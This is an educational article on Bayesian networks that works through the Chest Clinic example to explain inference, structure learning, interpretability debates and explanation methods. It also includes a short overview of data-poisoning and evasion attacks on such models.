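# Bayesian networks: how they are explained and how manipulated data can mislead them

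## Bayesian networks, how they are learned, and the kinds of attack

A Bayesian network is a statistical model of several uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. It consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. Each node in the graph stands for a variable, such as a disease or a test result, and arrows run from "parent" variables to their "children". No route along the arrows may lead back to its starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

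*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) lists artificial intelligence, decision analysis, economics, genetics and statistics among the fields that use Bayesian networks. Experts can draw the graph and fill in the tables by hand, or a program can learn both from records of past cases. People often call the models interpretable because anyone can look at the arrows and the numbers. But the quality of a learned network depends on the records used to build it, and someone who can tamper with those records, or with the facts of a new case, can change the network's conclusions.

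Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete combination of values:

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i)$$

With this factorisation, the network below needs 18 separate numbers for its eight yes/no variables, whereas a full table would need 255.

### The Chest Clinic network

*Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988) introduced a small fictitious example, often called "Asia", that researchers have reused ever since. A patient arrives at a chest clinic short of breath (dyspnoea). The cause may be tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, several of these, or none of them. A recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking makes both lung cancer and bronchitis more likely. A chest X-ray can show an abnormality but cannot distinguish tuberculosis from lung cancer. The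 network represents this with an extra variable, "either", which is "yes" whenever the patient has at least one of those two diseases.

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | none | 0.01 |
| Smoking | none | 0.50 |
| Tuberculosis | Visit to Asia | 0.05 after a visit, 0.01 otherwise |
| Lung cancer | Smoking | 0.10 for smokers, 0.01 for non-smokers |
| Bronchitis | Smoking | 0.60 for smokers, 0.30 for non-smokers |
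| Either | Tuberculosis, lung cancer | 1 with at least one of the diseases, 0 with neither |
| Abnormal X-ray | Either | 0.98 if "either" is yes, 0.05 if no |
| Dyspnoea | Bronchitis, either | 0.90 with both, 0.80 with bronchitis only, 0.70 with "either" only, 0.10 with neither |

*Graphical Independence Networks with the gRain Package for R* (Højsgaard, 2012) takes these values from the original paper. *Asia*, a worked example for the statistics program MultiBUGS, has the same values. The graph has eight arrows, one for each parent in the middle column.

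With no evidence, the probability of lung cancer is the average over smokers and non-smokers: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055.

Now suppose the X-ray is abnormal. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of lung cancer is the probability of having both the cancer and an abnormal X-ray, divided by the probability of an abnormal X-ray. A patient with lung cancer always has "either" = yes, so the numerator is 0.98 × 0.055 = 0.0539. The denominator also depends on tuberculosis, which has probability 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0104. The two diseases are independent in this network, so a patient has neither with probability 0.9896 × 0.945 = 0.9352, and at least one with probability 0.0648. An abnormal X-ray therefore has probability 0.98 × 0.0648 + 0.05 × 0.9352 = 0.1103, and the new probability of lung cancer is 0.0539 / 0.1103, or about 0.49. It isn't higher because so many patients have neither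 disease that they account for about 42 per cent of abnormal X-rays.

If the patient also smokes, the same calculation starts from a lung cancer probability of 0.10. The numerator becomes 0.098, the denominator 0.1517, and the answer about 0.65.

Evidence can enter anywhere in the graph. For a breathless patient who has been to Asia, Højsgaard calculates a probability of 0.10 for lung cancer and 0.81 for bronchitis. Summing over every combination by hand, as above, becomes hopeless in a large network. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's algorithm avoids this. It links the parents of each node to each other, drops the arrowheads, adds edges until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it, and then passes partial sums between small overlapping groups of variables in two sweeps. The Chest Clinic network breaks into six such groups, none with more than three variables. The method is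 exact, so a bad answer comes from a fault in the graph, the tables or the evidence, and an attacker can interfere with any of these.

### Which variables bear on which

The graph alone determines a good deal about which facts can matter to which conclusions. Three arrangements of arrows do all the work.

In a chain, such as visit to Asia → tuberculosis → either, learning the value at one end changes the probabilities at the other, unless the middle value is already known. A visit to Asia makes "either" more likely, but once we know whether the patient has tuberculosis, the visit no longer affects that probability.

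In a fork, two variables share a parent. Smoking is a parent of both lung cancer and bronchitis, so learning that a patient has bronchitis raises the probability of lung cancer from 0.055 to 0.07, because the patient is more likely to be a smoker. Once the doctor knows that the patient smokes, the probability of cancer is 0.10 with or without bronchitis.

A collider works the other way round. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both point at "either", and they are independent until we learn something about "either" or one of its effects. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, use this collider to illustrate explaining away. If we learn that a patient has at least one of the two diseases, the probability of lung cancer rises to 0.85. If we then learn that the patient has tuberculosis, which accounts for the finding by itself, the probability of lung cancer falls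 back to 0.055. The X-ray produces a weaker version of the effect. After an abnormal X-ray, the probability of lung cancer is 0.49, and learning that the patient visited Asia lowers it to 0.37, although trips to Asia have nothing to do with cancer.

Pearl's criterion of d-separation combines these cases into one rule. It applies to two variables and a set of other variables whose values we know. A path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, is active if every collider on it is in the known set or has a descendant there, and every other node on it is outside the set. If no path is active, the known set d-separates the two variables. Geiger and colleagues state that d-separated variables are independent in every distribution that factorises over the graph, and that any independence the criterion misses must fail in at least one such distribution. The criterion therefore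 finds every independence that can be established from the graph alone. They also give an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows.

However, different graphs can imply exactly the same independences. Such graphs are usually called Markov equivalent. For example, a → b → c, a ← b → c and a ← b ← c all imply that a and c are independent given b, and Bayes' theorem converts the tables of any one into the tables of the others. The graph a → b ← c is not equivalent to these, because it implies that a and c are independent when b is unknown. A collider whose two parents have no edge between them is called a v-structure. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) proved that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026)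 still builds on this form of the theorem.

In the Chest Clinic network, the arrow from the visit to Asia to tuberculosis can be reversed. If tuberculosis is given a probability of 0.0104, and the visit a probability of 0.048 for patients with tuberculosis and 0.0096 for those without, every combination of values keeps its original probability, apart from rounding. A doctor would find the new arrow absurd, since it suggests that the disease makes people travel, but no number of patient records could count against it. The direction of the arrows around smoking is not fixed either, and six graphs are equivalent in all. Renooij warns in *Surfing the waves of explanation* that readers take arrows for causes, although networks with different causal readings can represent the same distribution.

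### Learning the graph from data

One family of methods builds the graph from independence tests. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) describes it in detail. With perfect information about independence, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Put an undirected edge between every pair of variables. For the Chest Clinic that makes 28 edges.
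2. Test each pair for independence with nothing else known, and delete the edge if they pass. Smoking and the visit to Asia lose their edge here, and so do tuberculosis and lung cancer. The algorithm stores the "separating set" for each deleted edge, which at this stage is empty.
3. Test the surviving pairs again given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on until no node has enough neighbours left. Lung cancer and bronchitis lose their edge at this stage, with smoking as the separating set.
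4. Look at every trio a – b – c in which a and c have no edge. If b is missing from the separating set of a and c, make the trio a v-structure, a → b ← c. Tuberculosis and lung cancer had an empty separating set, so both get arrows into "either". Smoking does separate lung cancer from bronchitis, so no v-structure forms there.
5. Direct any remaining edge whose opposite direction would create a new v-structure or a cycle.

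The output may still contain undirected edges, because it represents a class of Markov-equivalent graphs that cannot be distinguished from the data.

The algorithm's guarantee requires that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. It also requires the distribution to be "faithful" to the graph, which means that it has the independences that d-separation implies and no others. The Chest Clinic breaks this second condition. *Asia (synthetic) data set by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, in the documentation of the widely used software package bnlearn, warns that standard learning algorithms cannot recover the true graph, because "either" has probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Once tuberculosis and lung cancer are known, "either" can take only one value, so it cannot vary with the X-ray. Step 3 of the PC algorithm therefore deletes the true edge between "either" and the X-ray.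 By then it has also cut the X-ray's other edges, which leaves the X-ray unconnected. Because these errors occur even with clean data, the damage from poisoning this data set is better measured against the graph learned from clean data than against the true one.

Real data can't establish independence with certainty, so the program runs a statistical test for each independence question. With yes/no variables this is commonly a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in the data with the counts expected under independence. The user picks a significance level α, and a smaller α tends to give fewer edges. If a pair is close to the threshold, a handful of records can change the result. A wrongly deleted edge can lead to further mistakes because it changes the lists of neighbours that later tests use.

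Colombo and Maathuis found that this can be very unstable even without an attacker. They ran the algorithm on measurements of 5,361 yeast genes in only 63 samples, shuffling the order of the variables 25 times. Each run produced about 5,000 edges. Roughly 1,500 of them appeared under every ordering, and about 2,000 appeared in half of the orderings or fewer. The ratio of variables to samples was extreme, and they consider the problem minor when there are few variables. They also propose modified versions of the algorithm that remove part or all of the dependence on order.

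The main alternative is to score candidate graphs and search for the best one. A typical score rewards a graph for making the data probable and penalises it for each extra number in its tables. Checking every graph is impractical because the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, reaching about 784 billion for eight variables. Programs therefore start from some graph and repeatedly add, delete or reverse one arrow, choosing the change that raises the score most. They stop when no single change raises the score, though a better graph may exist. The common scores are also the same for Markov-equivalent graphs, so this method cannot tell them apart either. To mislead the PC algorithm, an attacker has to push a test across a threshold, whereas misleading a scoring method requires making the wrong graph outscore the right one.

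### Learning the tables from counts

With the graph settled, filling in the tables is mostly counting. To estimate the probability of lung cancer in smokers, count the smokers in the records and see what share of them had the disease. Pure counting goes wrong for rare combinations, where it may return 0 or 1 on the strength of two or three patients. The standard remedy is a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over the possible contents of one row of a table. In practice it amounts to adding some imaginary patients before the count begins:

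$$P(\text{value }k\mid \text{parents in state }j)=\frac{N_{jk}+\alpha_{jk}}{\sum_{k'}\left(N_{jk'}+\alpha_{jk'}\right)}$$

Here N is the number of matching records and α is the number of imaginary ones. After updating on the data, the distribution over the row is still a Dirichlet, with the real counts added to the imaginary ones. The formula gives the mean of this distribution.

Invented records can more easily change a row of a probability table when the row is estimated from few real records. In a dataset of 10,000 patients with the proportions of the Chest Clinic network, about 5,000 smoke, and 500 of them have lung cancer. About 100 have visited Asia, and 5 of them have tuberculosis. With one imaginary patient added for each value (disease present or absent), the estimated probability of lung cancer among smokers is 501/5,002, or 0.100, and that of tuberculosis among visitors to Asia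 is 6/102, or 0.059. Adding 20 invented smokers with lung cancer raises the first estimate to 0.104. Adding 20 invented travellers with tuberculosis instead raises the second to 0.213, more than three times its original value.

Statisticians saw part of this problem from the beginning. In the discussion printed with Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, Frank Critchley counted 1,161 independent quantities in a modest 25-node medical network called MUNIN, and worried that "any (however unreliable) input produces apparently precise output". A. R. Thatcher suggested in the same discussion that, if experts could not supply reliable probabilities, a clinic might look up past patients who matched the new one and count how many had the disease. This method needs no assumptions about independence, but it soon runs short of matching patients. Breathless patients who have been to Asia make up about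 0.45 per cent of the Chest Clinic's population, so a thousand records would include four or five of them. A network gets around the shortage by estimating each table separately from all the records relevant to it, but one corrupted table can then affect the conclusions for many kinds of patient.

### Two related models

Some attack studies use close relatives of Bayesian networks. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence, such as the sounds in a spoken sentence. Each step has a hidden state, which depends only on the previous hidden state, and an observation, which depends only on the current one. The model is in effect a Bayesian network that repeats the same two tables at every step. A Markov random field has edges without arrows. Its joint distribution is a product of non-negative functions, one for each group of mutually connected variables, divided by a constant that makes the total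 equal 1. These functions need not be probabilities, so there may be no entry that a doctor could read as "the risk of cancer in smokers". The two kinds of model are still closely related. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's algorithm converts a Bayesian network into a Markov random field before computing anything, and F. P. Kelly, opening the discussion of their paper, described the network with arrows as "just a favoured method of specifying the field".

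### What an attacker can do

Security researchers sort attacks on learned models by when they happen. Poisoning changes the training data, so the program learns the wrong graph or tables, which affects every later patient. Evasion changes the evidence in a single case without changing the model. In the Chest Clinic network, for example, replacing one patient's abnormal X-ray with a normal one lowers the probability of lung cancer from 0.49 to about 0.001. The tables are still correct, so an auditor who checked them would not detect the attack.

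Attacks also differ in aim. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants a specific result, such as removing the edge between smoking and lung cancer or getting one patient a particular diagnosis. In an indiscriminate attack, any damage to the model is enough.

How much the attacker knows matters when judging an experiment. An attacker with full knowledge has the training records, the learning algorithm and its settings, such as α or the imaginary counts, so he can test the attack on his own computer until it works. One with partial knowledge might know which algorithm the clinic uses but have only a sample of its records, or he might be able to query the finished model and see its output. Experiments that assume full knowledge show roughly the worst case. A hospital clerk with access to the database may have nearly full knowledge, but an outsider usually won't.

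A poisoner can tamper with the records in four ways. He can add invented patients, as in the example of the 20 travellers. He can change values in real records, which an auditor could detect by checking the paper files. He can delete records, such as those of smokers who developed cancer, so that the collection misleads even though every remaining record is true. Or he can blank out single values, which researchers call adversarial missingness when someone chooses the blanks to mislead the learner. This is hard to detect because medical records have many innocent gaps and no visible entry is false.

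Most studies limit the attacker to a budget, because anyone who controls all the data can produce any model. The theory of robust learning expresses this budget as the corrupted fraction, ε, the share of training records that the attacker may replace. Replacing records is more powerful than adding them, since each replacement also removes a genuine record, so a budget of one per cent doesn't mean the same thing in every study.

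## Why Bayesian networks are called interpretable

People usually call Bayesian networks interpretable because their contents are easier to inspect than those of a neural network. If someone tampers with the clinic records used to build a Bayesian network, for example, the damage ends up in arrows and numbers that any doctor can look up. But "interpretable" covers three properties, and a network can have one without the others. A person may be able to read the model, follow its computation from the evidence to the answer, or understand why the probability came out as it did and what would change it.

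In the Chest Clinic network, anyone can read the entry of 0.98 for an abnormal X-ray, and a careful reader can follow the few lines of arithmetic from that X-ray to a lung cancer probability of 0.49. Many people who have done both will still wonder why an abnormal result on such a sensitive test doesn't make lung cancer more likely than not.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He separated transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which means extra information extracted from a finished model. A transparent model may be "simulatable", meaning that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It may be "decomposable", meaning that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by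 itself. Or it may have "algorithmic transparency", a term Lipton applies to the learning algorithm. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network will work on a new problem. Bayesian networks meet this last criterion only partly. Counting records to fill in a probability table gives one answer by a known formula, but a program that searches for the best-scoring graph can stop at one that isn't the best.

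Later authors kept these terms but changed their meaning. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) use algorithmic transparency to mean the user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output. They place Bayesian models in all three categories and mark post-hoc analysis as "not needed". Their criteria are generous, since a model still counts as algorithmically transparent when nobody can interpret its relationships without mathematical tools. They also concede that a network with overly complex variables can lose the other two properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists naive Bayes under algorithmic transparency and gives small decision trees as an example of simulatability. Naive Bayes is one of the simplest Bayesian networks, since the class is the only parent of every other variable.

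### The argument and its premises

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that Bayesian networks are transparent. He proposes putting one between a large language model and an official decision, such as whether to grant a welfare benefit. The language model would read the applicant's file and suggest values for variables such as employment status. The network, built around the conditions in the statute, would then compute the probability that the applicant is eligible. An applicant who disagreed could challenge a particular node or dependency. Leonelli objects that someone who disputes a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is only disputing an approximation that a different system produced.

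The case for inherent interpretability depends on four premises. The nodes stand for named things in the world. The arrows show which things depend directly on which, or which cause which. An expert can check each probability table without looking at the rest of the network. Inference follows the rules of probability, so no step from the evidence to the conclusion is obscure.

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 post by John Wentworth, points out that a Bayesian network's calculations don't depend on the names of its nodes. His example is a well-known network in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet. Replacing the names with random strings changes none of the calculations. Wentworth concludes that checking whether a node called "tree" tracks trees is no easier than checking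 what a neuron in a neural network responds to.

In a network built from ordinary clinical records, the variables' names have a source outside the model. If somebody filled in the tuberculosis column from laboratory tests, for example, an auditor can find that out. Names are much harder to justify for hidden variables, which have no column in the data. Suppose the clinic never asked about smoking. Lung cancer and bronchitis would still occur together more often than expected by chance, and a learning program might add an unobserved common parent to account for this. The program would label the parent's values only 0 and 1, and an analyst choosing names for them couldn't tell from the records whether the parent was smoking, age or polluted air.

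Several replies to Wentworth's post treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They argue that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000, but that models with a trillion or a quadrillion are both unintelligible. Another reply defends the structure itself. It argues that researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some large graph, and that with a Bayesian network they know this from the start.

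Correct node names also don't help if the nodes receive the wrong values. Leonelli imagines a program that extracts a legal condition from written statements but misses the relevant language so consistently that the estimated probabilities are reversed. The network's structure would not reveal the error.

An arrow in a Bayesian network doesn't necessarily mean that one variable causes the other. If the program at the clinic without smoking data can't add hidden variables, it will connect lung cancer directly to bronchitis. The resulting table would correctly show that 57 per cent of patients with lung cancer have bronchitis, against 44 per cent of those without. But curing one disease would not affect the other, because in this example smoking causes both. Lacave and Díez (2002) write in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* that mathematically a link, "considered by itself,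 has no meaning", and that it is causal only if there is a mechanism by which one variable influences the other. Markov equivalence makes the arrows even harder to interpret, since six graphs fit the Chest Clinic's data equally well.

Missing arrows can be more informative than the arrows that are present. The Chest Clinic network has no arrow from smoking to dyspnoea (breathlessness), so once a doctor knows whether the patient has bronchitis and the value of "either", knowing whether the patient smokes doesn't change the probability of dyspnoea.

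People still read arrows as causes, as Renooij warned. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, note that arrows in many learned networks indicate dependence, not definite causal links. But in the quiz they gave participants on a small cancer network, the correct answer to one question was that smoking "directly causes" lung cancer. Reading arrows as causes is harmless in a textbook example, but readers will do the same with a learned graph. Legal settings raise a further problem. Leonelli warns that a graph learned from past benefit decisions would reproduce what officials used to do, and in the cases that matter most, this may differ from what the statute requires.

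### Large tables and unfamiliar reasoning

The premise about tables holds up well in the Chest Clinic, where the largest table has four rows. A chest physician can judge whether 10 per cent is reasonable for lung cancer among the smokers he sees. But each additional yes/no parent doubles the number of rows. A yes/no variable with ten such parents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, each with its own probability. An expert who spent one minute on each row would need about 17 hours, and a database of 10,000 patients would contain fewer than ten records per row on average.

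Builders can avoid this with a rule that generates the table from fewer numbers. The commonest one is the "noisy OR", which treats the parents as separate causes that do not interfere with one another. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

$$P(\text{effect absent})=(1-c_0)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-c_i)$$

Here c_i is the probability that cause i produces the effect when it is present, and c_0 is the probability that causes outside the graph produce it. Ten causes then need 11 numbers instead of 1,024, and each number has a plain meaning, but the rule relies on an assumption that may be false. The dyspnoea table in the Chest Clinic network nearly fits the rule. If c_0, c_1 and c_2 are chosen to match the rows for neither condition, bronchitis only and "either" only, the rule gives a probability of 0.93 for a patient with both, whereas the table has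 0.90.

An entry in a probability table can also be hard to judge in isolation because its meaning depends on the other variables in the model. In Lipton's example from linear models, the association between vaccination and flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, adding or removing a parent in a Bayesian network changes the group of patients that a row of the table describes. Lipton's argument about size also applies to Bayesian networks. He denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

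*White-Box AI Model* (2025), an article about wireless communications, defends inference as interpretable because each Bayesian update has a clear statistical interpretation. It also says that information flows in an interpretable way in message passing, the exchange of partial sums in algorithms such as Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's. The defence is fair for a single use of Bayes' theorem, but few of those partial sums correspond to anything a doctor would ask about, so a programmer could verify all of them and still be unable to tell a patient why her probability went up.

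Lacave and Díez argued that Bayesian networks need explanations more than the older expert systems did, because the networks follow probability theory and don't try to imitate human reasoning. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion usually drawn from the same premise. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could list the rules that had led to a conclusion, and doctors could recognise that kind of reasoning. But researchers later showed that MYCIN's way of handling uncertainty was inconsistent and could give wrong results.

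Explaining away is one kind of reasoning that people find hard. No table in the Chest Clinic network shows that a visit to Asia can count against lung cancer after an abnormal X-ray, so a doctor who approved all eight tables one at a time would not come across the effect. Derks and de Waal acknowledge that correct results can seem counter-intuitive or wrong to users. When Babakov and colleagues introduced 124 members of the public to Bayesian networks, they left out this kind of reasoning because it might be too difficult, although the cases they then showed them included it.

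Perhaps for this reason, recent authors who call the networks transparent tend to propose explanations for them anyway. Lappas, Karampelas and Fesakis (2025), writing about education, describe them as "inherently transparent" and in the same sentence suggest combining them with other explanation tools, including SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. *Explainable Bayesian networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Pretoria, presents them as a transparent model that would benefit from better post-hoc explanation. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) describes a way to turn networks into logical circuits, from which a program can compute the reasons for a classification.

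These positions are consistent if "transparent" only means that a person can read the model. Explanations added to a Bayesian network can also avoid the fault Leonelli finds in post-hoc methods, because a program can calculate them from the network's own tables without building a second model to imitate the first. Leonelli worries more that readability will give false comfort. A badly specified graph produces reasoning that is coherent at every step, and officials may give that reasoning more authority than a bare answer because they can inspect it. The same would be true of a tampered graph.

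### What there is to explain

Lacave and Díez sorted explanation methods by what they explain: the evidence, the model or the reasoning. Derks and de Waal added the decision.

| What is explained | A doctor's question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Which conditions best account for this patient's breathlessness? | Values for some or all of the unobserved variables |
| Model | How are smoking and bronchitis related in general? | A graph, a table or a sentence |
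| Reasoning | Why is lung cancer at 0.49, and what if the X-ray had been normal? | The findings that moved the probability, and the paths they acted through |
| Decision | Do I know enough to start treatment? | The chance that further information would leave the decision unchanged |

Explaining the reasoning also includes explaining why the network didn't reach a conclusion the user expected. Explaining the evidence usually relies on the unstated assumption that the arrows are causal. A set of probable values can be calculated for any network, but it hardly explains the symptoms if its variables didn't cause them.

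Lacave and Díez also distinguish description, which presents what the network contains, from comprehension, which gets the user to see what follows from it. Much of what people mean when they call a network interpretable is description of the model. Derks and de Waal left explanation of the model out of their taxonomy because they were concerned with how and why a network reaches its predictions.

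### Explaining the model

The simplest method is to draw the graph and let the user open each node to see its table. Lacave and Díez classify this as description only, and note that large graphs become hard to read. Programs such as GeNIe and Analytica therefore let the user collapse a group of nodes into a single symbol and expand it again.

Colour can summarise the tables. Elvira, a program that several Spanish universities developed together, colours each arrow according to its sign. For yes/no variables, Lacave and Díez call an arrow from A to C positive if

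$$P(C=\text{yes}\mid A=\text{yes},\,b)>P(C=\text{yes}\mid A=\text{no},\,b)$$

for every combination b of the values of C's other parents. An arrow is negative if the inequality always goes the other way, null if the two sides are always equal, and "unknown" in all other cases. Six of the eight arrows in the Chest Clinic are positive. The exceptions are the arrows from tuberculosis and lung cancer to "either", which under this strict definition come out as unknown. A patient with lung cancer already has "either" = yes, so tuberculosis can't raise the probability any further. Allowing ties makes all eight positive.

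Lacave and Díez observe that most arrows in causal networks are positive, so colouring them by sign does little to distinguish them. The sign doesn't determine an arrow's direction either, since the reversed arrow from tuberculosis to a visit to Asia would also be positive. It also doesn't show the strength of the influence. A visit to Asia raises the probability of tuberculosis by 0.04, whereas bronchitis raises that of dyspnoea by 0.70 in a patient without tuberculosis or lung cancer and by 0.20 in a patient with at least one of them. Because the effect of bronchitis varies with the other parent, no single number can be the strength of its arrow. The noisy OR avoids this by giving each cause its own c_i. DIAVAL, an expert system that Díez built around heart ultrasound measurements, displays c_i for each noisy-OR link, together with a text about the causal mechanism.

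Other methods explain the network in words. Marek Druzdzel's templates turn a probability of 0.08 into "Cold is very unlikely". They turn a noisy OR into the statement that colds and allergies each very commonly cause sneezing (0.9), that neither affects the other's tendency to do so, and that other causes are unlikely (0.1). Lacave and Díez follow this with a sample sentence about independence, "Given sneezing, cold and allergy are independent", which is wrong for this model. If colds and allergies are independent to begin with, a sneezing patient has a cold with probability 0.44 if she has no allergy and 0.09 if she has one, which is another example of explaining away.

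Explanations of the model have helped the people who build networks. Lacave and Díez report that Elvira's explanation facility helped to debug HEPAR-II, a medical network. An expert can notice a sign or a sentence that looks wrong. Elvira can also print sentences of the form "The disease X has the following symptoms", but only after a person has marked which nodes are diseases and which are symptoms.

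Causal wording can be misleading when the graph is learned. If the program returned one of the other equivalent graphs for the Chest Clinic, a template could produce the sentence "bronchitis causes smoking", which a doctor would immediately reject. In the yeast data that Colombo and Maathuis used, a reversed arrow would produce a sentence that looked reasonable, because the data cover thousands of genes whose effects on one another are what researchers want to discover.

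## Explaining the evidence: the most probable and the most relevant causes

A doctor who sees an abnormal X-ray wants to know which values of the unobserved variables best explain it. Researchers disagree about what makes one explanation better than another and how many variables it should mention. In the Chest Clinic network, the answer for the same X-ray can be "lung cancer", "no lung cancer" or a list of seven values that includes bronchitis.

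### Three definitions of the best explanation

The most probable explanation, or MPE, gives a value to every unobserved variable. It is the complete combination u with the highest probability given the evidence e:

$$\text{MPE}(e)=\arg\max_{u}P(u\mid e)$$

For an abnormal X-ray, the MPE is a breathless smoker with lung cancer and bronchitis who doesn't have tuberculosis and hasn't been to Asia. This combination has a probability of only 0.235. It also includes bronchitis and breathlessness, neither of which can make an X-ray abnormal. Derks and de Waal also found irrelevant details in the MPE when they explained breathlessness in this network. The MPE correctly included bronchitis, but it also specified a normal X-ray and no visit to Asia.

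The maximum a posteriori explanation, or MAP, is shorter because the user first chooses some target variables. The program then sums over the remaining unobserved variables r and picks the most probable combination m of target values:

$$\text{MAP}(e)=\arg\max_{m}\sum_{r}P(m,r\mid e)$$

The MPE is the special case of MAP in which every unobserved variable is a target. A MAP answer must include a value for every target, even those unrelated to the evidence.

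Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, dropped that requirement. Their most relevant explanation, or MRE, may mention any non-empty subset of the targets. It is the partial assignment x with the highest generalised Bayes factor:

$$\text{GBF}(x;e)=\frac{P(e\mid x)}{P(e\mid \text{not }x)}$$

Here "not x" covers every other combination of values for the variables in x. The factor also equals the odds of x after the evidence divided by the odds before it, so it measures how much the evidence changes those odds, not how probable x has become. Yuan and colleagues suggest interpreting it with the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, on which 10 to 30 is strong evidence, 3 to 10 is substantial, and 1 to 3 is barely worth mentioning.

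### The abnormal X-ray

With lung cancer and tuberculosis as targets, there are eight possible partial assignments:

| Explanation | Probability before the X-ray | Probability after it | Generalised Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.055 | 0.489 | 16.42 |
| Cancer, no tuberculosis | 0.054 | 0.484 | 16.27 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.010 | 0.092 | 9.69 |
| Tuberculosis, no cancer | 0.010 | 0.087 | 9.64 |
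| Both diseases | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 8.93 |
| No tuberculosis | 0.990 | 0.908 | 0.10 |
| No cancer | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.06 |
| Neither disease | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.05 |

MAP compares only the four rows that give a state for both diseases and returns "cancer, no tuberculosis", with a probability of 0.484. MRE compares all eight rows and returns "cancer".

An abnormal X-ray has probability 0.98 in a patient with cancer and 0.0104 × 0.98 + 0.9896 × 0.05 = 0.05967 in a patient without it, a ratio of 16.42. Adding "no tuberculosis" to the explanation leaves the numerator at 0.98, because cancer already makes "either" true. The denominator rises slightly to 0.06023, because the patients who don't fit the explanation now include the few with both diseases, who usually have abnormal X-rays. The longer explanation therefore has a lower score, 16.27.

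Yuan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Adding y to an explanation x raises the score only if

$$\frac{P(e\mid y,x)}{P(e\mid \text{not }y,\,x)}>\frac{P(\text{not }x)}{P(\text{not }x\mid e)}$$

For "cancer" the right-hand side is 0.945/0.511, or 1.85. The left-hand side for "no tuberculosis" is exactly 1, so it is not added to the explanation. Therefore, whenever the evidence has made x more probable, adding a fact that doesn't change the probability of the evidence once x is known lowers the score.

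A doctor may want several candidate explanations, but the highest-scoring rows list cancer twice before reaching tuberculosis. Yuan and colleagues therefore remove any explanation that extends a shorter one without scoring higher, and any that scores lower than one of its own extensions. Of the explanations scoring above 1 in this example, only "cancer" and "tuberculosis" remain, which is close to what a doctor would write down.

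The choice of targets still matters. If "either" is a target, it ranks first with a factor of 0.98/0.05 = 19.6. Yuan and colleagues deliberately excluded explanations of the form "A or B", but this network contains one as an ordinary node.

### Causal explanation trees

None of these definitions uses the direction of the arrows, so all six equivalent graphs for the Chest Clinic give the same answers. An effect can therefore appear as an explanation of its cause.

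In *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2012) wanted explanations to include only causes. They also wanted to separate the observation that needs explaining from what else is known. For example, if a patient is breathless and smokes, the doctor wants to explain the breathlessness, and the smoking may be part of the explanation.

Their method relies on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing bronchitis makes an abnormal X-ray slightly more likely, because it suggests that the patient smokes. Giving a patient bronchitis, written do(bronchitis = yes), would leave the X-ray unchanged. To calculate the effect of an intervention, the program removes the arrows into the variable, fixes its value and leaves the other tables alone. Causal information flow then measures how much setting X would affect the result e. When the doctor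 has no other observations and the tree is still empty, it is

$$I(X\to e)=\sum_x\frac{P(x)\,P(e\mid do(x))}{P(e)}\log_2\frac{P(e\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}P(x')\,P(e\mid do(x'))}$$

The algorithm builds the tree as follows.

1. Put the variable with the largest flow to e at the root.
2. Draw a branch for each of its values.
3. On each branch, treat the values chosen so far as interventions and find the variable with the largest remaining flow.
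4. Stop a branch when the largest flow falls below a threshold.
5. Label each branch with the logarithm of P(e) under its interventions divided by the ordinary P(e).

If the "either" node is left out, as Nielsen and colleagues do, the flow to the abnormal X-ray is 1.09 bits from lung cancer, 0.18 from tuberculosis, 0.10 from smoking and 0 from bronchitis. Lung cancer has the largest flow, so it goes at the root of the tree. On the branch with cancer, nothing else can affect the X-ray, so that branch ends there. On the branch without cancer, tuberculosis comes next. The labels are 3.15 for cancer, 3.15 for tuberculosis without cancer, and −1.14 for neither.

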